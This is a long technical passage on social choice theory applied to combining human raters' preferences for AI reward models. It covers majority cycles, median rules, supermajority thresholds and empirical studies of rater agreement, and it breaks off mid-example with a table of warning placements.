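Three raters each put a weight of 0.8 on a different attribute and 0.1 on each of the other two.

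| Attribute with weight 0.8 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | A, B, C |
| Warmth | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | B, C, A |
| Brevity | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | C, A, B |

These are the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though the raters agree on all nine scores and all want more of every attribute.

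The cycle can occur even when raters weigh the attributes almost equally. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be a rater's weights on completeness, warmth and brevity, adding up to 1. A's lead over B is w₁ − 2w₂ + w₃, which equals 1 − 3w₂, so a rater prefers A to B exactly when warmth gets less than a third of the weight. Similarly, a rater prefers B to C when brevity gets less than a third, and C to A when completeness does. The majorities form this cycle whenever each attribute gets less than a third of the weight from most raters. For example, three raters produce it if each puts a weight of 0.34 on a different attribute and 0.33 on the other two.

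With such similar weights, though, it matters little which draft is chosen. The rater who slightly favours completeness, for example, gives the drafts totals of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99. A small improvement in one draft, such as raising A's completeness score from 3 to 4, would end the cycle. C would then beat A only if at least two raters put less than a quarter of their weight on completeness, and all three put about a third on it. A draft that scored 3 on everything would beat all three originals unanimously. Cycles of this kind occur only when responses trade one attribute for another, and the more alike the raters' weights are, the more closely matched the responses have to be.

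Adding raters does not prevent cycles. Suppose thousands of raters have weights spread evenly over every possible combination. The share who put less than a third of their weight on a given attribute is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with about 56% of the vote. In the previous section's Luce model, cycles came from asking too few people, so larger panels removed them. Here a larger panel makes the cycle more certain because the cycle exists in the whole population.

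### A triangle may have no median

We can picture each rater's weights as a point. With two attributes, the possible points form a line segment, and each pair of responses cuts it at one point. With three attributes, they form a triangle, and each pair cuts it along a straight line, separating the raters who prefer one response from those who prefer the other.

Part of the two-attribute argument still works in the triangle. If two raters both prefer A to B, so does any rater whose weights lie on the straight line between theirs, because A's lead over B for that rater is a weighted average of its leads for the other two, which are both positive. Economists call preferences with this property intermediate. On a single line, the property is the same as single-crossing, as *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) points out.

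Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, studied intermediate preferences with any number of dimensions. Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, explains his result using what she calls a total median, a point where every straight cut through it divides the population into equal halves. If such a point exists, the majority agrees with its ranking. Raters on a line segment always have a median, but raters spread over a triangle usually have no total median. When they cover the triangle evenly, the natural candidate is its centre, where all three weights are a third, but the cut between A and B passes through the centre and leaves 5/9 of the raters on one side.

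Demange also proves that majorities can be consistent however many attributes the responses have. This holds when the number of raters is odd, the types of rater form a tree, and any type that lies between two others shares every preference those two agree on. The result doesn't cover the three drafts, even if we add an all-round rater in the middle and treat the three specialists as branches. Two specialists agree that A is better than B, two agree that B is better than C, and two agree that C is better than A. Because the all-rounder lies between each pair of specialists, they would have to hold all three preferences, and no weighted sum can produce them.

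### Raters who disagree about which way is better

So far every rater has wanted more of each attribute. But some raters like long answers and others dislike them, so the weight on length can be positive or negative. With two attributes, this disagreement alone cannot cause cycles. If everyone wants more accuracy, we can fix its weight at 1 and let t be the weight on length. The lead of one response over another is still a straight line in t, so we can still order the raters from those who most dislike length to those who most like it. The median rater's ranking is again the majority's.

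Majority preferences can form a cycle if raters disagree, for both attributes, about whether more is better or worse. Suppose the attributes are length and humour, and three responses score (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 1).

| Rater | Weight on length | Weight on humour | Totals for A, B, C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long answers | 1 | 0 | 3, 2, 1 | A, B, C |
| Likes short, funny answers | −1 | 1 | −1, 1, 0 | B, C, A |
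| Dislikes humour | 0 | −1 | −2, −3, −1 | C, A, B |

No change in the scores would please all three of these raters. The first wants a longer answer and the third wants less humour, but the second dislikes both changes. With two attributes, majorities are consistent as long as some change in the scores would please every rater. We can then rescale each rater's weights so that this change is worth the same to all of them, which puts the raters on a line again. A developer who collects ratings for two disputed qualities could restore this guarantee by replacing one of them with a quality that everybody wants.

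Many raters want a particular amount of an attribute, rather than as much or as little as possible. Suppose a rater's ideal length is p and she scores a response of length y by −(y − p)². This expands to 2p·y − y² − p². The last term is the same for every response, so her ranking depends only on a weighted sum of two shared attributes: y, with a personal weight of 2p, and −y², with a weight of 1 for everyone. Ideal lengths therefore cause no cycles, which agrees with Black's theorem. If raters have ideal values for both length and formality, the same expansion gives three shared attributes (length, formality and minus the sum of their squares), which is enough to allow a cycle.

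### Stable winners need a rare balance

Political scientists have studied this last case in detail. They treat policies as points in a space and assume voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal. The three-draft example shows only that a cycle can happen, but the political scientists' results suggest that there is normally no winner in two or more dimensions.

Charles Plott published the best-known condition for a winner in 1967. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates it in terms of the direction in which a small change to the current policy would please each voter most. If there are finitely many voters with smooth preferences, and the current policy is the ideal of at most one of them, it is stable against small changes only if the remaining voters form pairs whose directions are exactly opposite. If the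 directions in one pair are even slightly off, some small change will win a majority. The paper extends the condition to a continuous population, where every cone of directions must contain as many voters as the opposite cone, and concludes that a winner would be rare.

Osborne's *Models in Political Economy* (2025) covers voters who judge policies by straight-line distance from their ideal points. It proves that a point in the plane is unbeaten if and only if at least half of the voters' ideal points lie on each side of every line through it, counting those on the line for both sides. With three voters, this requires all three ideal points to lie on one line.

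Suppose three raters' ideal values for length and formality are (2, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 8). The middle rater's ideal beats every alternative. Now suppose her ideal shifts to (5, 6), slightly more formal. A response at (5.5, 5.5) is closer to both other raters' ideals, so it beats (5, 6) by two votes to one. But it loses to (4.9, 5.9), which the first and middle raters prefer. Every response in the plane now loses to some other response. Demange likewise notes that even when the conditions for a winner hold, a change in one person's preferences typically brings cycles back.

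A panel of four is an exception, because Osborne shows that four ideal points in the plane always leave an unbeaten point. However, *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2022) proves that with an even number of voters and the usual smoothness assumptions, a unique unbeaten point inside the space always ties with at least one rival. The way raters measure distance also matters. If they add up the differences on two attributes (city-block distance), the point with the median value on each attribute is always unbeaten. Osborne notes that this result fails with three or more attributes.

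These theorems apply to weighted attributes when improving one attribute means worsening another. If a model could raise every score at once, all raters with positive weights would prefer that. At the limit of what the model can do, though, a warmer response has to be less complete or longer. With two attributes, the best achievable responses form a curve, and raters' favourites lie along it in the order of their weights. With three attributes, they form a surface on which each rater has a favourite point, and Plott's condition applies to movements along that surface.

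### From one response to almost any other

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that without a winner, majority voting generally doesn't confine the choice to a few reasonable compromises. For almost any two points in a space of several dimensions, a sequence of majority votes leads from the first to the second. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore reach almost any result, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. McKelvey assumed only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Norman Schofield had proved a related result in 1978, and the two are often cited together as the chaos theorem.

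The three drafts to the neighbour show how this happens. In each step of the cycle, the two raters in the majority prefer the winner by at least 0.7 points. A version of C with all its scores lowered by 0.3 therefore still beats A. A version of B lowered by 0.6 beats the lowered C, and a version of A lowered by 0.9 beats the lowered B. After three votes, each won by two to one, the raters have replaced A with a draft that is 0.9 points worse on every attribute.

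A developer could make this mistake by releasing a new version of a model whenever most raters prefer it to the current one. Each release would look like progress, but comparing the latest version with a much older one would reveal the loss. A single reward model cannot cause such a cycle, because its scores always give a consistent ranking.

The theorem shows that such a path exists but doesn't show how likely anyone is to follow it. The path also needs suitable intermediate options, which a short list of responses may lack. Such a list may well have a Condorcet winner. A language model can vary its answers almost continuously, so the set of responses it could give is closer to the theorem's assumptions than a ballot with five names is. Feld and Grofman, in *Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, say that without a stable point we should expect most or all alternatives to be in the top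 cycle, meaning that each can beat every other directly or through a chain of votes. Majority preferences would then rule out few, if any, responses.

A developer who can offer several responses faces a much easier problem. In *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024) look for a small set of options where more than half of the voters prefer some member of the set to any given option outside it. They report that five options are enough, whatever the voters' preferences, and prove that four are enough with two attributes and city-block distance. For the three drafts, A and B would be enough, because two of the three raters prefer one of them to C. Offering such a set gives users a choice of styles, but it does not produce the single ranking that a reward model needs.

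### How large must a majority be to rule out cycles?

Another remedy is to count a collective preference only when a large enough majority supports it. This does not work for every population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, note that without restrictions on preferences, cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity. For example, if ten equal-sized groups of raters each care about a different one of ten attributes, ten responses can form a cycle in which 90% of raters prefer each response to the next.

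Caplin and Nalebuff found that a much lower threshold is enough if voters' attitudes are similar enough. A 64% rule eliminates all cycles under their restrictions on the form of each person's preferences and on how those preferences vary across the population. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extended the result to more general conditions, showing that no alternative can win the 64% of the vote needed to beat the average voter's favourite.

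The argument is easiest to follow when raters' weights are spread evenly over the possible combinations. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any straight cut through the centre of mass of a convex region leaves at least (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of the region on each side, where n is the number of dimensions. With three attributes, the possible weights form a triangle, so n is 2 and each side has at least 4/9 of the raters. The centre of mass represents the raters' average weights. If a rater with these weights prefers y to z, at least 4/9 of all raters agree, so at most 5/9 can prefer z. The average rater therefore shares any preference held by more than 5/9 of raters. Because the average rater's ranking contains no cycle, these large majorities cannot form one either.

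The weights on k attributes add up to 1, so they have k − 1 dimensions. This gives the following thresholds for evenly distributed weights.

| Number of attributes | Largest majority that can oppose the average rater |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 57.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% |
| 10 | 61.3% |
| No limit | approaches 63.2% |

No lower threshold would be enough. With three attributes and evenly distributed raters, exactly 5/9 of the vote supports each step of the cycle among A, B and C, and similar cycles exist with more attributes.

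Real weights are probably not spread so evenly, but the result extends to any distribution whose density has a concave logarithm. This includes the bell curve and, roughly speaking, other distributions with a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. The limit is then 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, for any number of attributes, and rounding up gives the 64% in the title. If the distribution is lopsided, the threshold may need to be higher than the one in the table. Even with two attributes, more than half of raters can then oppose the average rater, though no majority can oppose the median one.

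### When the average rater loses

The condition fails if raters belong to separate groups. Suppose 70% of raters put a weight of 0.9 on the first of two attributes, and 30% put 0.1 on it. The average weight is 0.66. A rater with that weight prefers a response that scores (5, 5) to one that scores (6, 1), but the 70% prefer the (6, 1) response. A rater with the median weight, 0.9, agrees with the majority. The majority's choice may not be the better one, though, because each of the 70% gains only half a point from it and each of the 30% loses 3.5 points.

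The three specialists who rated the drafts are also separate camps. Each step of their cycle has two-thirds of the vote, so a 64% rule would not have prevented the cycle or the slide to a worse draft. A developer also cannot rely on the threshold with a panel of three raters, even if the population they are drawn from meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem is about shares of the whole population, and a two-to-one vote among three raters is weak evidence that 64% of the population agrees.

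Even when the condition holds, a 64% rule leaves every pair with a smaller majority undecided, while a reward model has to order all pairs. Scoring responses with the average weights gives a complete ranking that never contradicts a majority above the threshold, though it can contradict smaller ones. This is an argument for averaging when there are three or more attributes and no median to use, but choosing one set of weights for everyone raises questions that the theorem does not address.

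The average also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose the developer in the mortgage example doubles the scale for completeness, so that 9 becomes 18. To keep the same rankings, each rater has to halve the weight on completeness relative to brevity. Rescaling each rater's two weights to add up to 1 turns the completeness weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.67, 0.33 and 0.11. The median rater is still the same person with the same ranking, but the average, converted back to the old units, moves from 0.50 to 0.54. If raters switch from one response to another at a weight of 0.52, the change of scale alone would reverse the average rater's choice.

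## Do raters agree more about attributes than about overall quality?

The guarantee for two attributes holds only if raters agree on the scores and differ only in their weights. If they disagree on the scores, majority preferences can form a cycle even with a single attribute. Suppose three raters care only about safety but disagree about how safe each response is, and rank the responses as Ana, Ben and Cleo did in the original fever example. The majorities still form a cycle, even though the raters' weights are identical.

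Some differences in scoring do no harm. A lenient rater who adds a point to every score still prefers the same responses. A rater who spreads the scores on an attribute twice as widely acts like one who gives that attribute twice the weight. But raters need to agree on the order of the responses on each attribute, and on the relative size of the gaps between their scores.

### Studies that asked both questions

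In an early comparison, raters agreed more about attributes than about overall quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had a team of 70 raters rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also collected a single overall preference on responses from the same round of training. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on harmlessness and 61.7% on overall preference.

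Two people who flip coins agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If c is 50%, the three figures become 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23, so agreement was weak even on the separate attributes. The choice of prompts also favored splitting feedback by attribute. Many prompts asked for something harmful, where a refusal is the safest response and the least helpful one, so raters who were asked a single overall question had to settle that conflict themselves.

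Larger datasets from NVIDIA suggest the opposite. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 raters in the United States score responses for five attributes on a five-point scale, with at least three raters per response. For the follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published judgments by three to five raters per pair on which response was better and by how much. Both teams measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

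| What raters judged | Kappa at first | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |

Raters here agree no more about any attribute than about overall preference. Helpfulness hardly counts as a separate attribute, because the guidelines in *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, define it as how useful and helpful the response is overall.

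The right-hand column overstates how much raters agree, because the HelpSteer2 team discarded about half of all annotations, including those for responses whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for overall preference on 40,476 newer samples, which is close to the filtered figure. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about the better response in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

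The table may still understate how much raters agree about attributes. Differences in leniency lower agreement when raters score each response separately, but not when they compare two responses. Nearly all the responses were also coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of leniency by asking which of two responses has more of an attribute. Seven people judged 23 pairs of responses, first overall and then on two or three attributes per pair. They agreed on 62.1% of overall comparisons and 92.3% of attribute comparisons.

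This is the best result for decomposition from human raters, but Cao and colleagues chose the cases to show differences clearly. They included 21 of the pairs because language models had disagreed about the winner, so low overall agreement was likely. On the two control pairs, the raters agreed on every overall comparison but on only 84.7% of the attribute comparisons. A random sample of pairs could give a much smaller gap, or none.

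The same study had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. The models agreed on 74.0% of overall comparisons and 88.2% of attribute comparisons. However, the researchers asked the overall question once but asked each attribute question twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and dropped the attribute answer if it changed. With a single answer to each question, the 19 more reliable models agreed 76.7% of the time overall and 76.5% on attributes. When "no clear difference" also counted as an answer, kappa was higher for overall preference (0.491) than for attributes (0.425), so the models agree about attributes mainly where the difference is plain.

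### When high agreement means little

Raters can agree on a high percentage of items because one answer is nearly always right. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Kappa was 0 because the first person could have accepted every pair without reading it and reached the same agreement. *I play of the cello* (2026), a study of unnatural phrasing in several languages, also reports high agreement with a kappa of 0 on a set of sentences where one answer was always correct.

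Both numbers are correct. The percentage shows that the two people rarely differed, and kappa shows that the data are not enough to determine whether they would recognise the same exceptions. This matters for attributes such as harm. Most responses to everyday prompts are harmless, so raters could agree on 99% of them and still disagree on every hard case.

Average agreement across attributes also depends on how many of them are easy to agree on. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, found substantial to near-perfect agreement on the correct use of honorifics and the handling of harmful questions. Agreement was lower on conciseness and on whether the assistant asked for clarification at the right moment. A developer could raise the average by adding a criterion that nobody disputes, such as whether the response is in the right language, without resolving any existing disagreement.

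Agreement about conciseness depends heavily on how the question is worded, because people can agree about which answer is longer without agreeing about whether it is too long. The language models in *JudgeProfile* agreed 96.5% of the time on which of two responses was more verbose, when both saw a difference. HelpSteer2's raters, who rated how verbose each response was, had an initial kappa of 0.342.

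### Do raters weigh attributes differently?

Decomposition also assumes that raters weight attributes differently. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how important various attributes of AI responses were to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed the answers from 1,396 of these people in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*.

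| Attribute | Mean importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 16.2 |
| Well written | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Safe | 80.5 | 25.1 |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76.0 | 19.8 |
| Creative | 69.8 | 22.2 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 26.3 |

Nearly everyone wants helpful and factual answers, while opinions vary widely on safety and on whether an answer should reflect the user's values. But rating each attribute on a separate slider doesn't show how people trade one against another. If someone gives 90 to both safety and helpfulness, we can't tell what they want a model to do when the two conflict.

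People's stated priorities are also only loosely related to what they reward. Participants who prioritized an attribute tended to prefer responses from models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not reliably prefer responses that scored higher on a computed measure of it, such as the density of names and numbers as a proxy for factual content. Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Its average weight was 0.23, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers, other things being equal.

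Cao and colleagues found that language models, too, weight attributes differently from one another. They estimated each model's weights from its overall choices, using the same attribute judgments for all models, and the average correlation between two models' weights was 0.575. When two models both gave clear answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

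The study gives less support to the idea that disagreement comes mainly from weights. A model's own attribute judgments and weights predicted 82.2% of its overall choices. Using another model's weights reduced this to 79.9%, while using another model's attribute judgments reduced it to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements differ in size, so the drops do not measure how much each source contributes. Still, the models' disagreement about attributes was clearly not negligible.

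### Halo effects

A rater's general impression of a response can bias her judgment of each attribute. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work. One attribute can also bias the judgment of another. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive responses sounded and found that assertiveness strongly biased raters' judgments of factual accuracy.

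Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants considered longer responses more factual. This could be a bias too, though longer responses may contain more facts. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business plan shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

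Halo effects can raise or lower agreement. If raters share a general impression, they may agree on every attribute without having considered any of them separately. If they disagree overall, that disagreement carries over to the individual attributes. Suppose Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones. Asked which of two answers is more accurate, each may favour the one they already prefer, and the developer records a disagreement about accuracy that is really about length.

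The seven people in *JudgeProfile* gave their overall preference first, which should encourage a halo effect. Yet when two of them chose different winners, they agreed on 89.9% of attribute comparisons, so the effect was probably weak where differences were easy to see. One precaution is to use separate raters for attributes and overall quality, as *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* did. Another is to ask about something narrow. Participants testing DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), received a single rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to get the chatbot to break it.

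### Fewer dimensions than attributes

Correlated attributes carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so one combined score captures 97% of the variation in the two. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (93.0 against 92.4).

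If every pair of k attributes has correlation r, a common formula counts them as k/(1 + (k − 1)r²) dimensions. Seven uncorrelated attributes therefore count as seven dimensions. PRISM participants scored 21 models on seven attributes, and the models' average scores had a mean correlation of 0.92 between attributes, which gives about 1.15 dimensions. Part of this correlation may be a halo effect, and part is surely that better models do better at everything. Chen and colleagues found that the small differences left after removing general quality still mattered to people who cared about the attribute in question.

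Even if real feedback has at most two dimensions, the guarantee may not apply, because it also requires a change that would please every rater. The three drafts to the neighbour have only two dimensions, since their scores for completeness, warmth and brevity always add up to 6 and any two scores determine the third. But the fixed total also means that no change would please every rater, and the majorities form a cycle.

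The sign of the correlations between attributes therefore matters as well as their size. When the correlations are positive, one response is often better on every attribute, so raters agree that it is better however they weight the attributes. Positive correlations are strongest in a mixture of good and bad responses. A developer can learn little from them about a good model's best responses, where attributes have to be traded off against each other.

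### Noise or disagreement?

Two raters may give different answers because they want different things or because one of them answered carelessly. Asking the same person twice helps to distinguish these causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

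Suppose each rater has a fixed preference but reports the wrong response with probability e. Two reports then match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2, whether they come from the same person or from two people with identical preferences. At that level of noise, the 69% agreement on helpfulness in *Safe RLHF* would be consistent with no real disagreement. The tasks were different, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why agreement between raters is hard to interpret without asking the same rater the same question more than once.

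In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were in form, in meaning and overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.606 for form, 0.373 overall and 0.329 for meaning, so splitting the question improved agreement on form but not on meaning. Yet when raters judged the same pairs again, they repeated their exact score for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 18 for form and 16 overall. The sample is small, but these results suggest that raters had stable but differing ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

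Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no stable preference. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart out of 100. By this measure, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with nearly the same content.

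Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. These cases were already known to be inconsistent, so the figures do not mean that most feedback is meaningless. PRISM participants also scored up to four responses side by side, so the same greeting may deserve a different score next to different alternatives.

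Inconsistency also affected the results of majority voting. More consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that noise can bias the outcome in one direction. Part of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look more reliable than lenient ones. A developer who removes inconsistent raters to reduce noise could therefore also be removing the more lenient point of view.

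Repeating questions also doesn't reveal when raters interpret an attribute differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each rater can give consistent answers while judging a different attribute from the others.

### Which attributes do raters share?

The most detailed comparison of attributes comes from the 19 more reliable language models in *JudgeProfile*. The figures below count only cases where both models' judgments showed a clear difference, and the last column shows how often that happened.

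| Attribute | Agreement in all cases | Agreement when overall winners differ | Both saw a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| Level of detail | 95.5% | 94.2% | 56.3% |
| Harmfulness | 94.6% | 94.0% | 6.4% |
| Warmth | 92.9% | 89.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct final answer | 91.4% | 66.4% | 21.9% |
| Respectfulness | 88.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% |
| Neutrality | 87.6% | 77.7% | 7.0% |
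| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% | 24.8% |

Raters seem to agree widely about attributes that describe how much of something a response contains. When models choose different winners, they also seem to disagree about correctness, but this is partly because correctness matters so much to the overall choice that disagreement about it is a likely reason for the split. These disputes usually have a right answer, and a developer can often settle them with a reliable source or an expert.

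Agreement is harder to reach on harm, and the models' high agreement covers only the few pairs with a clear difference. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated prompts that a safety classifier had got wrong, and their kappa for safe against harmful was 0.55. Their verdict differed from the original dataset's label on 27.5% of prompts. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a safety dataset related to *Safe RLHF*, notes that human labels remain inconsistent even after extensive training. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled some of that data under a different policy and traced the changes to definitions. The original labels treated neutral factual information about something dangerous as safe, while the new policy could treat it as helping someone do harm. A precise definition would make raters agree more, but whoever writes it decides much of what the raters would otherwise disagree about.

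Agreement about tone varies. Language models largely agree on which response is warmer, but agree less on which is more respectful. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three people tagged the emotions in conversations, and any two of them shared, on average, only 22.5% of the tags that either used. There is less data on fairness. The closest attribute in the table is neutrality, and two models seldom both rate the responses as clearly different on it.

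The favourable case of two attributes with shared scores is therefore realistic for some prompts. For a factual question, a developer could check accuracy against sources and count the words by computer. Nearly everyone wants accuracy, so majorities would stay consistent even if raters disagreed about length, provided they cared about nothing else in the responses. When raters disagree about what is harmful, respectful or fair, there are no shared scores, and the developer needs to combine the raters' judgments on that attribute before weighing it against other attributes.

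## What happens when raters vote on each attribute separately?

A developer can have all raters vote on each attribute separately, then combine the results. This works best for an attribute that raters want at a particular level, such as length. Suppose five raters want answers of 50, 80, 120, 200 and 400 words, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their preferred length. These preferences are single-peaked, so the median, 120 words, beats every other length in a majority vote. Raters also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the rater who wants 400 words claims to want 1,000, the median stays at 120, while the average rises from 170 to 290.

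The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a family of rules has this resistance. Each rule adds some fixed votes, known as phantom voters, and takes the median of all the votes. Two phantoms at 100 words would move the result above from 120 to 100. Four phantoms at zero would instead move it to 50, the lowest real vote, which might suit an attribute where the strictest rater should set the limit. A developer can therefore build in a default or a bias towards caution without giving raters a reason to misreport.

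### One median per attribute

With several attributes, the natural extension is to take a median for each. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, proved that this is essentially the only way to get a strategyproof rule, one under which no rater gains by misreporting. They assumed that preferences are separable, so that what a rater wants on one attribute does not depend on the others, and that the rule picks a combination whenever all raters consider it ideal. Under these assumptions, every strategyproof rule consists of a separate rule for each attribute that uses only the raters' ideal levels for that attribute.

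This result requires separability. Border and Jordan show that if the rule must also handle raters whose ideal length shifts even slightly with the formality of the answer, only dictatorship is strategyproof.

A similar theorem holds for yes-or-no attributes. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes voting by committees, where each attribute has its own list of coalitions large enough to decide it. For example, one rater might be enough to add a safety warning, while adding a joke might take four out of five. If preferences are separable and every combination of attributes must be a possible outcome, committee rules are the only strategyproof ones.

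The result also depends on how the developer defines the attributes. Suppose three raters say how many words an answer should spend on explanation and on examples, and their ideals are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (100, 100). The median is 100 for each part, so the model writes 200 words in total. If the developer instead asks about the total length and the difference between the two parts, the medians are 100 and 0, so the model writes 50 words of each. Two of the three raters prefer this shorter answer if they judge by straight-line distance from their ideals. Averaging would give about 67 words of each either way.

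In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) studied how much the choice of attributes matters when each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal. Whichever attributes people vote on, taking medians produces at most twice the total dissatisfaction of averaging. For two attributes with independent, identically distributed ideals and a log-concave density, voting on the total and the difference achieves at least 88% of the best possible result in a large population. But redefining attributes can destroy separability. If a rater cares more about the explanation than about the examples, the total she wants depends on how the answer divides it between them.

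### If there is a Condorcet winner, which response is it?

When raters weight attributes differently, majority voting over whole responses can produce cycles, but voting on each attribute separately always gives an answer. *On division of the question* (Kadane, 1972) shows that if preferences are separable, every combination of attribute levels is available, and a Condorcet winner exists, then that winner is the combination chosen by majority vote on each attribute.

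Suppose the Condorcet winner is informal, but a majority wants a formal answer. Because preferences are separable, everyone who wants formality prefers a response that is formal but otherwise identical to the winner. That response therefore beats the supposed winner, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every attribute. It depends only on how many raters prefer each response, so it holds even if raters weigh the attributes differently.

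The theorem does not establish whether a winner exists. If there is none, Kadane shows only that the attribute-by-attribute result belongs to the top cycle, which can include every response.

The result can even be an answer that every rater dislikes. Suppose an answer can include a joke, an emoji and a rhetorical question. Each of three raters dislikes a different one of these features, which lowers their score by 1 point, and likes the other two, which raise it by 0.3 each. Each feature wins by two votes to one, so the answer includes all three, and every rater scores it 0.4 points below a plain answer. In Kadane's version, each of three proposals taxes one voter a dollar and gives the other two thirty cents each.

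This is possible because raters can weight the features differently. If all raters used the same weights, the majority choices on yes-or-no questions would have the highest total agreement of any combination, so the raters could not all prefer a different one.

### Missing combinations and linked attributes

Kadane's proof changes one attribute while keeping the others fixed, so it fails if no response has the new combination. Suppose no answer to a medical question can be both complete and short, and raters must choose between a long, complete answer and a short, incomplete one. One rater wants completeness and brevity but cares more about completeness. Another wants completeness and enjoys long answers. The third cares only about brevity. The long answer wins by two votes to one, although two of the three raters want brevity.

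A developer could settle the attributes in sequence, letting each decision limit the next. The result can then depend on the order, since starting with completeness leads to the long answer and starting with brevity leads to the short one. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014) study this problem in *The Condorcet set*. The order matters whenever the majority decisions on separate questions cannot all be satisfied at once.

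Voting on each attribute separately fails in a different way when raters' preferences about one attribute depend on another. Suppose an answer about medication can have a warning at the top, at the end, in both places or in neither.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Top only | End only | Neither | Both |
| Rater 2 | End only | Top only | Neither | Both |
| Rater 3 | Both | Top only | End only | Neither |

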